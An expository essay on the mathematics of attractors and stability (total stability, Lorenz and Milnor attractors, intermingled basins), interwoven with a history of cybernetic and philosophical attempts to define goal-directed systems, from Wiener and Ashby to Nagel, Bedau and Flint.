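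Attractors persist under a much weaker condition than structural stability. Let A be a closed and bounded set that is asymptotically stable under x′ = f(x). By the converse theorems, there is a smooth function V that is zero on A and falls along every other path in the basin. Let N be the set of states near A where V ≤ k, with k small enough that N is closed, bounded and inside the basin. On the boundary of N, V falls at a rate of at least some m > 0. Let G be the greatest steepness of V there. If the rule changes from f to g, V changes along the new paths at the rate

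∇V · g = ∇V · f + ∇V · (g − f) ≤ −m + G|g − f|.

This is negative if |g − f| < m/G everywhere on the boundary. Then N is still a trapping region and, by Conley's construction, contains an attractor of the new system. Since k can be arbitrarily small, a small enough change keeps this attractor arbitrarily close to A.

The argument depends on the size of the change but not on its derivatives, so it still holds for the steep ripple above, which turned one equilibrium into seven. All seven lie within 0.001 of zero, and every path still ends at one of them.

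The attractor inside N can also change form in other ways. Barge and Sánchez-Gabites (2026), in *Generalized Hopf bifurcations*, prove that its basin keeps the same topological type as long as the trapping region survives, even when the attractor changes form. For maps that don't reach every state, they first extend the basin backwards to fill in artificial holes. *Structural stability for the bidirectional cyclic negative feedback systems* (2025) considers a kind of stability between survival of the attractor and survival of the pattern. In these systems the variables form a ring and each acts on its neighbours. Paths settle on a single periodic orbit or on equilibria and the paths connecting them, and this remains true after small smooth changes, even ones that break the ring structure.

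Persistence is also useful when only an approximate model is available. *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (2026) looks for trapping regions in a simplified model of a system with many variables. If the model's error is small enough, the corresponding region of the original state space is a trapping region for the true system.

### Why a robust target needs a tolerance

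The rule

x′ = εx − x³

shows what can happen to a target at a single point. At ε = 0, every path converges to the origin, though slowly: from 1 it takes about 50 time units to reach 0.1 and about 5,000 to reach 0.01. The origin is asymptotically stable but not hyperbolic, since the slope there is zero. *The One-dimensional Version of Peixoto's Structural Stability Theorem* (2023) uses only calculus to treat rules of this kind, for which hyperbolic equilibria are the heart of the matter.

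At ε = 0.01 the origin is still an equilibrium, but the slope there is now +0.01 and nearby paths leave it. New equilibria appear at ±0.1, where the slope is −0.02, and every path except the one that starts at exactly zero converges to one of them. The system therefore no longer tends to reach the target if the target is the point zero, but it still does if the target is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2.

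Barge and Sánchez-Gabites study the general pattern in which an attractor turns into a repeller and "expels" new attractors, which shrink back onto it as the parameter returns to its critical value. They show that every attractor of a flow can undergo such a change under some family of rules, although some attractors of maps cannot.

For a tolerance r around zero, the rate at the edge is εr − r³, which points inward as long as ε < r². A tolerance of 0.2 therefore allows any ε below 0.04, but a tolerance of 0.02 allows only ε below 0.0004. A tolerance of zero allows no positive ε.

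Even a hyperbolic equilibrium needs a tolerance, because a small push can move it. Adding a constant push δ to x′ = −x moves the equilibrium from zero to δ, where it is still hyperbolic and attracts every path. Adding δ to x′ = −x³, whose equilibrium at zero is not hyperbolic, moves the equilibrium to the cube root of δ, so a push of one millionth moves it by a hundredth. The advantage of hyperbolicity is that it makes the displacement roughly proportional to a small push.

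If the perturbations in Flint's definition include changes to the system's dynamics, a system with a target of exactly √2 can tolerate only changes that leave its resting point at √2, such as a small change in step size. Most other changes shift the resting point. To cover these, the definition has to widen the target to a neighbourhood of √2, whose width determines which changes count as harmless.

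### Total stability and the size of the change

Ivan Malkin had already treated persistent disturbances and changes of dynamics together in 1944. An equilibrium is *totally stable* if, for every ε > 0, there are positive δ₁ and δ₂ such that a path starting within δ₁ of it stays within ε of it forever under any disturbance smaller than δ₂. The disturbance can depend on time and state. Malkin showed that uniform asymptotic stability guarantees total stability. If the rule doesn't vary in time, asymptotic stability is enough, because it is always uniform. *Restricted total stability and total attractivity* (Zappalá, 2006) also gives Malkin's stronger result of 1952, that for any smaller distance η, the path eventually comes within η of the equilibrium and stays there if the disturbance is weak enough. The result doesn't determine where the path settles, or whether it settles at all.

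The converse is false, since a totally stable equilibrium need not attract anything. Let

x′ = −x³ sin²(π/x), with x′ = 0 at x = 0.

The rate is zero at 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so a path that starts at ⅓ stays there. Between these resting points, every path moves towards zero. At x = 0.4 the inward speed is 0.064, so a disturbance weaker than that cannot push a path outward past 0.4. Similar barriers lie arbitrarily close to zero, but the closer ones stop only weaker disturbances.

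Peter Seibert proved in 1968 that this holds in general. An equilibrium is totally stable exactly when it has arbitrarily small closed and bounded neighbourhoods that are asymptotically stable. The theorem makes precise the idea of a target with a tolerance. A family of regions around the point resists the disturbance, and the point itself needn't attract any path. *On the problem of total stability for periodic differential systems* (Salvadori and Visentin, 2011) extended the theorem to rules that repeat periodically in time.

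Like the converse theorems, these results don't establish how small a disturbance has to be. *Intensity of attraction*, a measure that Richard McGehee introduced for maps and Meyer and McGehee extended to differential equations, is the largest strength of disturbance that can act forever without driving the system out of the attractor's basin. In the continuous version of the square-root problem, x′ = −4x(x² − 2), a disturbance must push the state from √2 down past zero to drive it out of the basin. The upward rate it must overcome peaks at about 4.35, so that is the intensity. For the stepping program, the limit on a steady push was about 0.0044 per pass, which is the intensity times the step size. Yu and Wang (2026), in *From Flows to Maps*, prove that under suitable conditions the two figures agree in this way in general as the steps get smaller.

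The intensity also applies to changes in a system's dynamics. Krakovská and colleagues report that Meyer and McGehee proved that if a new rule differs from the old one by less than the intensity, some closed and bounded region contains the attractors of both, and paths that start there under the new rule never leave. But that region may be much wider than any useful tolerance. For the system that estimates √2, a steady downward push of 4.3 is within the limit, yet it leaves the estimate near 0.89 instead of 1.41.

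## Purpose defined as return to a goal, 1943 to 1992

Long before Flint, several engineers, biologists and philosophers proposed that having a purpose means reaching some condition from many starting points and despite disturbances. They wanted to explain purpose in terms of ordinary causes. A falcon's dive seems to depend on a catch that hasn't happened yet, and a later event can't cause an earlier one. If purpose is only a pattern of convergence, nothing has to act backwards in time. But a pendulum coming to rest shows the same pattern, and philosophers spent decades looking for a further requirement that would exclude it.

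### Negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. According to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, the device never worked very well, but working on it convinced them that feedback was fundamental to purposive machines. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned this idea into a theory of purpose.

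In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in this sense, but a clock doesn't, because its movement has no final condition. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under *negative feedback*, where the object's remaining error relative to the goal controls what it does next. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before any new signal from the frog could correct it.

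A machine guided by feedback can still miss its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots and swings more and more widely until it misses its target. They compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The square-root program also overshoots by growing amounts near √2 when its step size is above 0.125, because each correction leaves a larger error on the other side. Control by error and convergence are therefore different criteria, and a machine can meet the first without having an attractor at its goal.

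### Adaptation as stability

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who had published a theory of adaptive mechanisms in 1940, accepts the pendulum as goal-seeking in *Design for a Brain* (1952). If someone moves it to the right, a force pushes it to the left, and vice versa. Ashby is willing to call the behaviour of every stable system goal-seeking, and sees nothing metaphysical in doing so.

Ashby treats living things the same way. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps variables essential to life, such as blood sugar, within limits, so an adapted animal and its environment form a system that is stable in that region. The psychologist William McDougall had contrasted a billiard ball, which doesn't go back when someone pushes it, with a guinea pig, which keeps turning back towards its hole. Ashby thought McDougall's account of what seemed most characteristic of life was an excellent description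 of stability. Flint's 2020 essay also uses billiard balls to make this distinction.

Like Flint, Ashby assigns the property to the whole system and not to a part. Two systems that are stable separately may be unstable together. For example, x′ = −x and y′ = −y both decay to zero, but if each variable also pushes the other, with

x′ = −x + 2y, y′ = −y + 2x,

then any path that starts with x = y > 0 grows exponentially.

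Ashby's best-known contribution is a machine, the *homeostat*. Each of its four units carries a pivoted magnet and sends out a current proportional to the magnet's deviation from the centre. This current turns the other magnets. The strength and direction of this effect depend on a 25-position stepping switch in each unit, whose values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The four switches together have 25⁴ = 390,625 settings. Under some settings the magnets return to the centre after a push, and under others they move farther away. When a magnet passes about 45°, its unit's switch keeps stepping to new positions until the magnet comes back.

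In one demonstration with a single unit, the operator reversed the connection between output and input, which made the magnet run away. The next switch position happened to restore stability. After a second reversal, three positions failed and the fourth worked. Ashby also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The homeostat found a setting that was stable with the fibre, and became unstable when the operator removed it.

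Ashby calls such systems *ultrastable*. Reversing a connection changes the magnets' dynamics, but the homeostat still recovers the same target. An ordinary automatic pilot with its controls connected backwards would keep increasing the aircraft's roll. A damped pendulum can't recover its target either, since it would settle at the top if gravity reversed. Ultrastability therefore adds something to having an attractor, but Ashby points out that it depends on which variables one counts. If the state includes the switch positions as well as the magnets, the homeostat has eight variables and a single fixed rule, and is an ordinary stable system. Flint's insistence on describing the whole physical system has the same effect.

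### Matching the response to the disturbance

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defines purposiveness by a match between response and circumstances. Suppose that an earlier event c affects both the environment, e(c), and the system's response, r(c), and that the two jointly produce an outcome ψ(e, r). Let G be the set of outcomes that count as the goal. In simplified notation, the response is *directively correlated* with the environment if, for all c and c′ in some range of possible events,

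ψ(e(c), r(c′)) is in G exactly when c = c′.

Each response has to produce the goal in its own circumstances and fail in the others. A response that works whatever happens doesn't count.

A heated room shows how this works. Let T be its temperature in degrees Celsius, let T₀ be the temperature outdoors, and suppose that

T′ = −(T − T₀) + u,

where u is the heater's output in degrees per hour. A thermostat sets u to 24 times the shortfall below 20°. If it is 0° outside, the heater settles at 19.2 and the room at 19.2°. If it is 10° outside, the heater settles at 9.6 and the room at 19.6°. Let G be the range from 19° to 21°. Both matched pairs reach it, but exchanging the two heater outputs would give room temperatures of 9.6° and 29.2°. The earlier event c is the change in the weather, which affects the heater by way of the room.

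Conant and Ashby restate Sommerhoff's scheme in terms of sets and use an airport as their example. The response is the events in the control tower, and the rest of the system includes the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel. Ashby had been rewriting directive correlation in set theory since 1958, according to the entry *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* in the index to his journal.

Richard Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) relies on a simpler idea, *plasticity*. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), and again in lectures in 1977, Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with *persistence*, which means that the system compensates for disturbances within some range. He called this the *system-property*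 view because it makes goal-directedness a property that a system has through the organization of its parts. His standard example was mammalian blood, which stays at about 90 per cent water because the kidneys remove water from it and the muscles release water into it.

In dynamical terms, plasticity requires a basin that contains more than one state. A single push only gives the system a new starting state, so persistence after such a push is not a further requirement. Persistence is a separate requirement only when a disturbance continues or the system's dynamics change.

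### The equilibrium problem

A marble in a bowl is plastic and persistent. Bedau (1992), in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, uses the term *equilibrium problem* for the task of excluding such systems while still counting the blood as goal-directed. Ashby did not exclude them. Nagel rejected this because almost every process would then be goal-directed and the word would distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that if a goal is the state a system returns to, a faulty system is assigned the wrong goal. If a thermostat sticks and holds a room at 35°, it returns to 35°, but most people would say it is failing to reach 20°.

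Saying that a system has a goal when people care where it ends up doesn't help either. Undiscovered organisms presumably have goals even though nobody cares where they end up, and caring where a marble ends up doesn't give it a goal.

Nagel's own solution, which he took from Sommerhoff, was to require *independent* variables. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the other at the same moment. The pendulum seems to fail this test because its restoring force at angle θ is −sin θ in the units used earlier, so the angle determines the force. The thermostat seems to pass. A room at 15° calls for a heater output of 120, but the output is still zero if someone has just switched the heater on.

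This difference can be written into the equations by giving the heater a response time τ:

u′ = (24(20 − T) − u)/τ.

Now T and u can start at any pair of values, and the thermostat then adjusts u to match T. But as τ shrinks, u follows T more closely, and in the limit T determines u, just as the angle determines the force on the pendulum. The room behaves almost the same with a very small τ as with none. Independence in this sense therefore depends partly on how much detail the model includes. It also depends on which variables one picks, since a pendulum can have any angular velocity at any angle.

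Bedau tests six versions of the condition, some of them Nagel's and others repairs that a defender might try.

| Proposed condition | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band, whose length varies with the temperature, passes |
| There are at least two independent restoring forces | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
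| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| The restoring forces are independent of the deflecting forces | Most working goal-directed systems fail, because they balance the two |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | A marble in a bowl passes |
| The causal link between deflection and restoration is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

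The fifth version is Nagel's reply to critics. He considers the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the connection between them comes from the machine's construction and not from the laws of nature alone. Bedau answers that the marble's balance also depends on construction, because no force brings the marble back if someone smashes the bowl. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* similarly finds that negative feedback doesn't separate the governor from simpler stabilizing processes. It also notes that the governor doesn't hold the engine's speed constant, just as the thermostat above never quite reaches 20°.

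Nagel also had doubts, and in 1961 he called it "an open question" whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis (quoted in Suppes, 2012, *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*). By 1977 he defined independence relative to the known laws of nature. Suppes regards this as an honest admission about the state of science, but the definition means that a system's classification could change when physics does.

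### Goals that are never reached

Other critics thought the definition excluded too much. The philosopher Richard Taylor was the first to attack the 1943 paper at length, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener list the points Taylor attacked, including their definition of behaviour, their use of "correlation" and their claim that a system may reach a final condition.

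In 1959 Israel Scheffler gave the problem its lasting form with the example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole when there is no mouse. The cat's goal can't be a final relation to a mouse that doesn't exist, and no signals from a mouse can guide the cat. Scheffler also raised the difficulty of multiple goals. The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so its crouching fits the goal of getting cream as well as the goal of catching a mouse.

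The natural repair is to define the cat's purpose by what it would do if a mouse appeared. Tugby shows why this is hard to make exact. Suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon just as a mouse came out. The cat would then ignore the mouse, although it is waiting for one now. One could add "unless something gets in the way", but if anything that prevents the catch counts as an obstacle, the definition is true of every cat, including one that isn't waiting for a mouse.

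Stability theory makes the "would" precise, because the dynamics assigns a path to every state, including states that never occur. But a basin identifies where a system will end up, and the critics were asking what it is trying to reach. In Scheffler's example, if the state space includes the cat, the owner and the salmon, the present state either lies in the basin of "cat has mouse" or it doesn't. When the hole is empty it doesn't, so the system isn't heading for that outcome, and the theory fails to give the answer the example requires.

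Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, concludes that no version of the systems view can exclude the marble, pick out a unique goal and also allow for goals that are never reached. For Okasha, the most promising remaining candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. A salmon could then be heading for its native stream even if the stream has dried up. If goal-directed processes turn out not to share such a feature, Okasha thinks we should accept that people project goals onto nature.

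A representation has to be more than an adjustable parameter. Otherwise the tilt of a bowl would count as one, since tilting the bowl moves the marble's resting place. So the thermostat's dial doesn't qualify just because turning it moves the attractor. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama keep the older requirement that behaviour compensate for disturbances, but they also require it to end in a suitable way, for instance by registering success or by giving up coherently. Convergence to an attractor includes no such event.

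### Value and energy

Bedau argues that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl needn't benefit anything. If an animal kept its balance with an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl, the object would move exactly as the marble does, but it would contribute to the goal of staying upright, which is good for the animal. Bedau concludes that a system's internal dynamics can't determine whether its behaviour is goal-directed. If this is right, no theorem about attractors could determine it either, because two systems with identical dynamics could differ in whether they have goals.

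Bedau argues that a simple equilibrium system inside a complicated solar system would still have no goal. This is a reply to the objection that the animal adds a lot of dynamics around the marble. The example shows that complexity alone isn't enough to give a system a goal, but some other property that animals have and solar systems lack might be.

Value also doesn't identify the goal. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water during the day and so keep the light around them roughly constant. They probably benefit from something that goes along with the light level, such as avoiding predators, so the state they maintain is different from the good it does them. Bedau offers value only as a necessary condition, and allows that the condition may be met if someone merely believed the system would be useful.

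None of Bedau's six conditions concerns energy, but Rosenblueth and colleagues had already required in their 1943 paper that purposeful behaviour be *active*, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. A pushed pendulum swings on the energy of the push, so its return to rest is passive and has no purpose. Francis Heylighen later set a related requirement, that a goal-directed system be far from equilibrium.

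The energy condition excludes the two standard counterexamples, the marble and the pendulum, but not the torpedo. It still admits some systems that Bedau would reject. One of his elaborate pendulums swings above a battery-powered electromagnet, and if the battery is part of the system, the system is active. A pendulum clock, a more familiar case, draws energy from a spring or a falling weight and returns to its usual swing after a small nudge. Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude the clock only because it has no final condition. Ashby counts a steady cycle as stable if neighbouring paths lead into it, and on that view the clock's regular swing is as good a target as a state of rest.

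## Cycles, chaos and rival definitions of an attractor, 1963 to 1994

A target can be a whole cycle of states if the regular swing of a pendulum clock counts as one. From the 1960s, mathematicians also studied targets on which the motion never repeats, and the usual definitions of an attractor excluded some of these targets. Later definitions lead to different conclusions even about the runner on the circular track. The choice of definition matters for Flint's purposes because each one guarantees robustness against different disturbances.

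### Limit cycles and the satellite

A *limit cycle* is a closed path with no other closed paths close to it. Henri Poincaré introduced the idea in the 1880s. If a limit cycle is stable, neighbouring paths spiral towards it. The standard example comes from the Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol, who studied radio circuits in the 1920s:

x′ = y, y′ = −x + μ(1 − x²)y, with μ > 0.

This is the weight on a spring again, with friction that depends on the weight's position. The friction slows the weight when |x| is above 1, but is negative and speeds it up when |x| is below 1. Small swings therefore grow and large ones shrink, and for small μ they all settle at an amplitude close to 2. The weight stays at rest only if it starts at exactly x = y = 0.

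The cycle is asymptotically stable, but the position along it isn't. A state pushed ahead along the cycle stays ahead for ever, just as a pendulum clock doesn't recover the right time after a nudge. The cycle can be the target if the goal is to keep swinging, but not if it is to show the correct time.

Without friction, the weight also traces closed paths, but they form a continuous family. A push moves the state from one path to another, and it stays on the new one. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963) gives the general reason in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*. If a quantity such as energy never changes, its final value is its starting value.

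Flint's *The ground of optimization* confuses these two kinds of loop. Flint first says, correctly, that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because a push sends it into a different orbit. But a later passage on dynamical systems theory gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which it isn't under gravity alone. Suppose a satellite circles 7,000 km from the Earth's centre and a push speeds it up by 10 metres per second. The average of its nearest and farthest distances rises by about 19 km, each lap takes about 23 seconds longer, and nothing returns the satellite to its old orbit. A satellite can have a limit cycle if it has thrusters that correct its orbit. Air drag alone doesn't produce one, because it lowers the orbit until the satellite falls to the ground.

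### The Lorenz system

Lorenz wanted to know whether constant heating could produce a flow that never repeats. The 1963 paper reduces a layer of fluid heated from below to three variables. X is the strength of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and Z is the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line. They obey

X′ = σ(Y − X), Y′ = rX − Y − XZ, Z′ = XY − bZ,

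with σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28.

No path escapes to infinity, because the distance from the point (0, 0, 38) falls whenever the state is outside a certain ellipsoid. Any large enough sphere around that point is therefore a trapping region. The growth rate of a small volume is the sum of ∂X′/∂X, ∂Y′/∂Y and ∂Z′/∂Z, which is −(σ + 1 + b), or about −13.67, at every state. The volume of a region of starting states thus shrinks by a factor of about 860,000 in each unit of time, and the set where paths end up has zero volume.

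Lorenz points out that a region can lose its volume by flattening into a surface instead of shrinking to a point. At r = 28 the system has three equilibria, one without convection and two with steady convection in opposite directions, and all three are unstable. Lorenz computed a path in steps of 0.01 time units, starting close to the equilibrium without convection. The path made growing swings around one of the two convecting equilibria until about step 1,650, when it crossed over to the other. After that it switched between the two at irregular intervals.

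Lorenz also found that each peak of Z almost exactly determines the next. If M is the height of a peak, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the relation is roughly

M → 2M if M < ½, M → 2 − 2M if M > ½.

A small error in M doubles at every peak, so an error of one millionth of the range grows to the whole range after twenty peaks. Paths can separate while volumes shrink because the system stretches regions in one direction and compresses them much more strongly in another. The long-run average rates of stretching and compression are about 0.91, 0 and −14.57, which add up to −13.67.

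Exploratorium's *Chaotic Attractor* describes how a chaotic system returns to its attractor after a disturbance, while the noise grows until it determines the large-scale behaviour. A push on van der Pol's cycle causes a constant timing error, but on Lorenz's attractor the error grows until the disturbed and undisturbed systems are in unrelated places. One can predict that the system will be on the attractor, but not where on it the system will be at a distant time. Lorenz concluded that accurate long-range weather forecasts may well be impossible.

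### Strange attractors and their statistics

In 1971 David Ruelle and Floris Takens proposed that sets of this kind explain turbulence, and named them *strange attractors*. Lev Landau and Eberhard Hopf had described turbulence as a combination of many independent oscillations. Such a combination doesn't amplify small errors. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Strange attractor*, an arbitrarily small change to a flow that combines three or more independent frequencies can produce a strange attractor, and the new flow can be structurally stable.

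"Strange" can refer to the shape of an attractor or to the motion on it, and Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, shows that neither implies the other. For example, a map on a cylinder can double the angle and halve the distance from a central circle at each step. The attractor is the circle, which is smooth, but errors in the angle double at every step. Other attractors have infinitely fragmented shapes but orderly motion. There is still no standard definition of an attractor, and *Maximal attractors for perturbations of unimodal maps near a homoclinic tangency* (2026) notes that the literature contains many that are not equivalent.

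The trapping sphere guarantees that the Lorenz system has an attracting set, but for decades nobody could rule out a stable cycle too long for simulations to reveal. Simulations are unreliable evidence on this question because a computer has finitely many states, so every numerical solution eventually repeats. In *Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems and the Definition of Attractors*, Ruelle (1981) mentions loops of only about 1,000 steps in calculations of another well-known attractor.

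Warwick Tucker settled the question in 1999 with a computer-assisted proof that the system has a strange attractor at the standard parameters and that this attractor survives small changes to the equations. Tucker's program enclosed bundles of paths in small boxes, with guaranteed bounds on rounding errors, and followed them from one crossing of a horizontal plane to the next. Near the origin, where paths can linger for arbitrarily long, Tucker used a formula instead.

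The attractor also has predictable statistics. An *SRB measure*, named after Yakov Sinai, Ruelle and Rufus Bowen, gives the fraction of time that paths from a set of starting states with positive volume spend in each part of an attractor. Tucker's attractor has exactly one such measure. The Lorenz equations stay the same if X and Y both change sign, so this measure must be symmetric, and almost every path spends half its time with X positive.

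These statistics can change even if the pattern of paths doesn't. In Ruelle's example, a small change to certain structurally stable maps of the torus leaves the paths topologically equivalent but lowers the entropy of the measure, which is the average rate at which the motion produces unpredictability. A goal defined by long-run frequencies therefore needs a stricter kind of robustness than structural stability.

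### Attraction with and without stability

Milnor traces the idea of an attractor with more than one state to a 1964 paper by Joseph Auslander, Nam Bhatia and Peter Seibert. They defined an attractor as a compact set that all nearby paths approach, whether or not the set is Lyapunov stable. Most later authors required some form of stability. Ruelle and Takens, for instance, required that a neighbourhood of the set shrink onto it over time. Milnor at first wrote that this doesn't imply asymptotic stability, but his correction, *On the concept of attractor* (1985), shows that it does if every small enough neighbourhood shrinks in this way.

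The stable version is still commonly used. *Attraction of the core and the cohesion flow* (2025) applies it to cooperative games. *Compositionality of Global Dynamics in Product and Skew-Product Systems* (2026) uses Conley's version, which is based on trapping regions.

An asymptotically stable set need not be small. *Attraction and Repulsion* gives the map x → x²(3 − 2x), for which the whole interval from 0 to 1 attracts its surroundings. The points 0 and 1 also attract their own surroundings separately, and every start between them except ½ converges to one or the other. A definition meant to pick out a small target has to exclude the states in between. *Maximal attractors for perturbations of unimodal maps near a homoclinic tangency* does this by requiring a single path that comes arbitrarily close to every state in the attractor.

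Milnor thought that the existing definitions excluded too much. One example is the map x → x² − c with c = 1.401155…, the value at which this family of maps passes from periodic to chaotic behaviour. Almost every starting point converges to the same *Cantor set*, a set so fragmented that it contains no interval. But every state has starting points arbitrarily close to it that land on unstable periodic orbits instead. Every neighbourhood of the Cantor set therefore contains points that do not converge to it, so the map has no attractor by most of the earlier definitions.

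The Cantor set would be an odd target to call fragile, because it is Lyapunov stable and lies inside arbitrarily small asymptotically stable sets. Seibert had shown that, for an equilibrium, the second property is equivalent to total stability.

Milnor's own definition replaces "all nearby states" with a condition on volume. A closed set A is an attractor if:

- the set of starting states from which the system ends up in A has positive volume;
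- no smaller closed set attracts the same starting states, ignoring differences of zero volume.

An attractor is *minimal* if no smaller closed set attracts a positive volume of starting points. The *likely limit set* is the smallest closed set that contains the destinations of almost all starting points. Every continuous map of a smooth compact space has a likely limit set, which is its largest attractor. A minimal attractor may not exist. For example, if nothing in a system ever moves, every closed set of positive volume attracts itself and contains a smaller closed set of positive volume.

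MathWorld states that conservative systems do not have attractors. Under Milnor's definition, such systems can have attractors, but when the dynamics preserves volume, each attractor is identical to its basin except for a set of zero volume. Flint's condition that the target be small relative to the basin excludes these cases.

Milnor's definition has no stability requirement, so for the runner, whose angle changes at the rate θ′ = 1 − cos θ, the point θ = 0 is the only attractor. After a push of 0.01 radians past the line, the runner takes about 400 units of time to come back within 0.01 of it. Milnor's most extreme example is the map

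f(x) = 4x(1 − x²)² for |x| ≤ 1, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

Close to zero, each step multiplies x by almost 4, so zero repels nearby points. But from almost every starting point, x eventually exceeds 1, and the next step takes it to exactly zero, which is the map's only attractor. For example, a start at 0.03 goes to 0.12, 0.47, 1.14 and then zero.

Milnor left stability out of his definition so that every smooth map on a compact space would have an attractor. *Locally topologically generic diffeomorphisms with Lyapunov unstable Milnor attractors* (2016) proves that in some regions of the space of systems, a topologically typical system has an unstable attractor. It was not known at the time whether there was a region where every system has one.

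Milnor describes attractors that disappear, suddenly expand or suddenly contract after an arbitrarily small change in the dynamics, and conjectures that any attractor that changes only slightly must be Lyapunov stable. An asymptotically stable attractor can suddenly contract, but it cannot disappear or suddenly expand. The map x → x² − c has an interval as its attractor at c = 1.543689…, but arbitrarily close values of c give a periodic orbit that occupies a small part of that interval. Such a contraction does no harm to a target set, because the system still ends up inside or very close to the original set.

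Ruelle's 1981 definition treats the runner differently because it includes small disturbances. Ruelle uses Conley's equivalence classes of chain-recurrent states, and calls a class an attractor if arbitrarily small jumps cannot take the system out of it. The runner's whole circular track is one such class, so it is the attractor. Ruelle shows that under suitable conditions, a system with small, bounded random disturbances is eventually almost certain to be near such attractors.

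### Attractors defined by time spent

Yulij Ilyashenko's *statistical attractor* leaves out places that paths keep visiting but spend a vanishing fraction of their time in. *Milnor Attractors of Skew Products with the Fiber a Circle* (2015) defines it as the smallest closed set that contains the statistical limits of the paths from almost all starting points. A state belongs to a path's statistical limit if, for every neighbourhood of the state, the fraction of time that the path spends in that neighbourhood doesn't tend to zero.

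A pendulum with a motor shows the difference. Let E be its energy, which is 2 in the upright position, and let

θ′ = ω, ω′ = −sin θ − c(E − 2)ω, with c > 0.

The motor adds energy when E is below 2 and removes it when E is above 2, so every starting state except hanging at rest converges to the curve E = 2. On this curve the pendulum falls from upright, swings through the bottom and rises towards upright again. A pendulum that starts with less energy swings higher each time and spends longer near the top. Eventually each swing takes about 8c time units longer than the last, but the time away from the top stays about the same, so the fraction of time near the top tends to 1.

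The statistical attractor is only the upright position, while Milnor's likely limit set is the whole curve, because the pendulum keeps falling over. An engineer who needs the pendulum to stay up would reject the statistical definition, but someone who only needs it up most of the time might accept it.

The same distinction applies to the runner with a steady tailwind. With a tailwind of 0.001, the runner circles for ever, taking about 140 time units per lap, but still spends about 94 per cent of its time within half a radian of the line. This share approaches 100 per cent as the tailwind weakens. The target is therefore robust in the sense that the runner spends most of its time near it, though the runner never stays there.

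For some systems the choice of definition hardly matters. *Milnor Attractors of Skew Products with the Fiber a Circle* proves that, for a class of systems in which one process drives another that moves on a circle, typically the statistical and Milnor attractors coincide and are Lyapunov stable.

### Riddled and intermingled basins

An attractor with a trapping region has an open basin, so a small enough push can't move a state out of the basin. (*Transfinite Topological Dynamics* (2025) extends time so that a system can continue from the limit of an infinite run, and the basin may then be open only within part of the state space.) A basin can have positive volume without containing any open region. In 1992 James Alexander, Ittai Kan, James Yorke and Zhiping You described *riddled* basins, where every neighbourhood of every state in the basin contains a positive volume of states that end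 up elsewhere.

In 1994 Kan, in *Open sets of diffeomorphisms having two attractors*, announced examples with two *intermingled* basins: every open region, however small, contains a positive volume of each. A simple version, whose ingredients *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction* (2009) gives, uses a cylinder with angle x, measured in full turns, and height y between 0 and 1:

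x → 3x (mod 1), y → y + (1/32) cos(2πx) y(1 − y).

Near the bottom edge, each step multiplies y by about 1 + cos(2πx)/32. This factor is above 1 as often as below it, but its logarithm averages about −0.00024. A path that stays near the bottom edge therefore approaches y = 0, with y shrinking on average by a factor of e about every 4,100 steps. Paths that stay near the top edge approach it in the same way. Each edge attracts a set of starting points with positive area and is a Milnor attractor.

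But tripling leaves the angles x = 0 and x = ½ in place. At x = 0, y rises at every step and approaches the top, while at x = ½ it falls towards the bottom. Repeated tripling stretches any short interval of angles until it covers the whole circle, which takes 13 steps for an interval one millionth of a turn wide. Some states that start in the interval then stay close to x = 0 for long enough to end at the top, and others stay close to x = ½ for long enough to end at the bottom. *Schwarzian Derivatives and Cylinder Maps* proves that, in general, if there are two such angles and both basins have positive area, the basins are intermingled.

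However small a push is, it can therefore change which edge the system reaches. The odds of reaching each edge still depend on where the system starts, since a state very close to one edge usually ends there. *Multifractal analysis of intermingled basins and blowout bifurcations* (2025) describes an index of how riddled a basin is at a given point.

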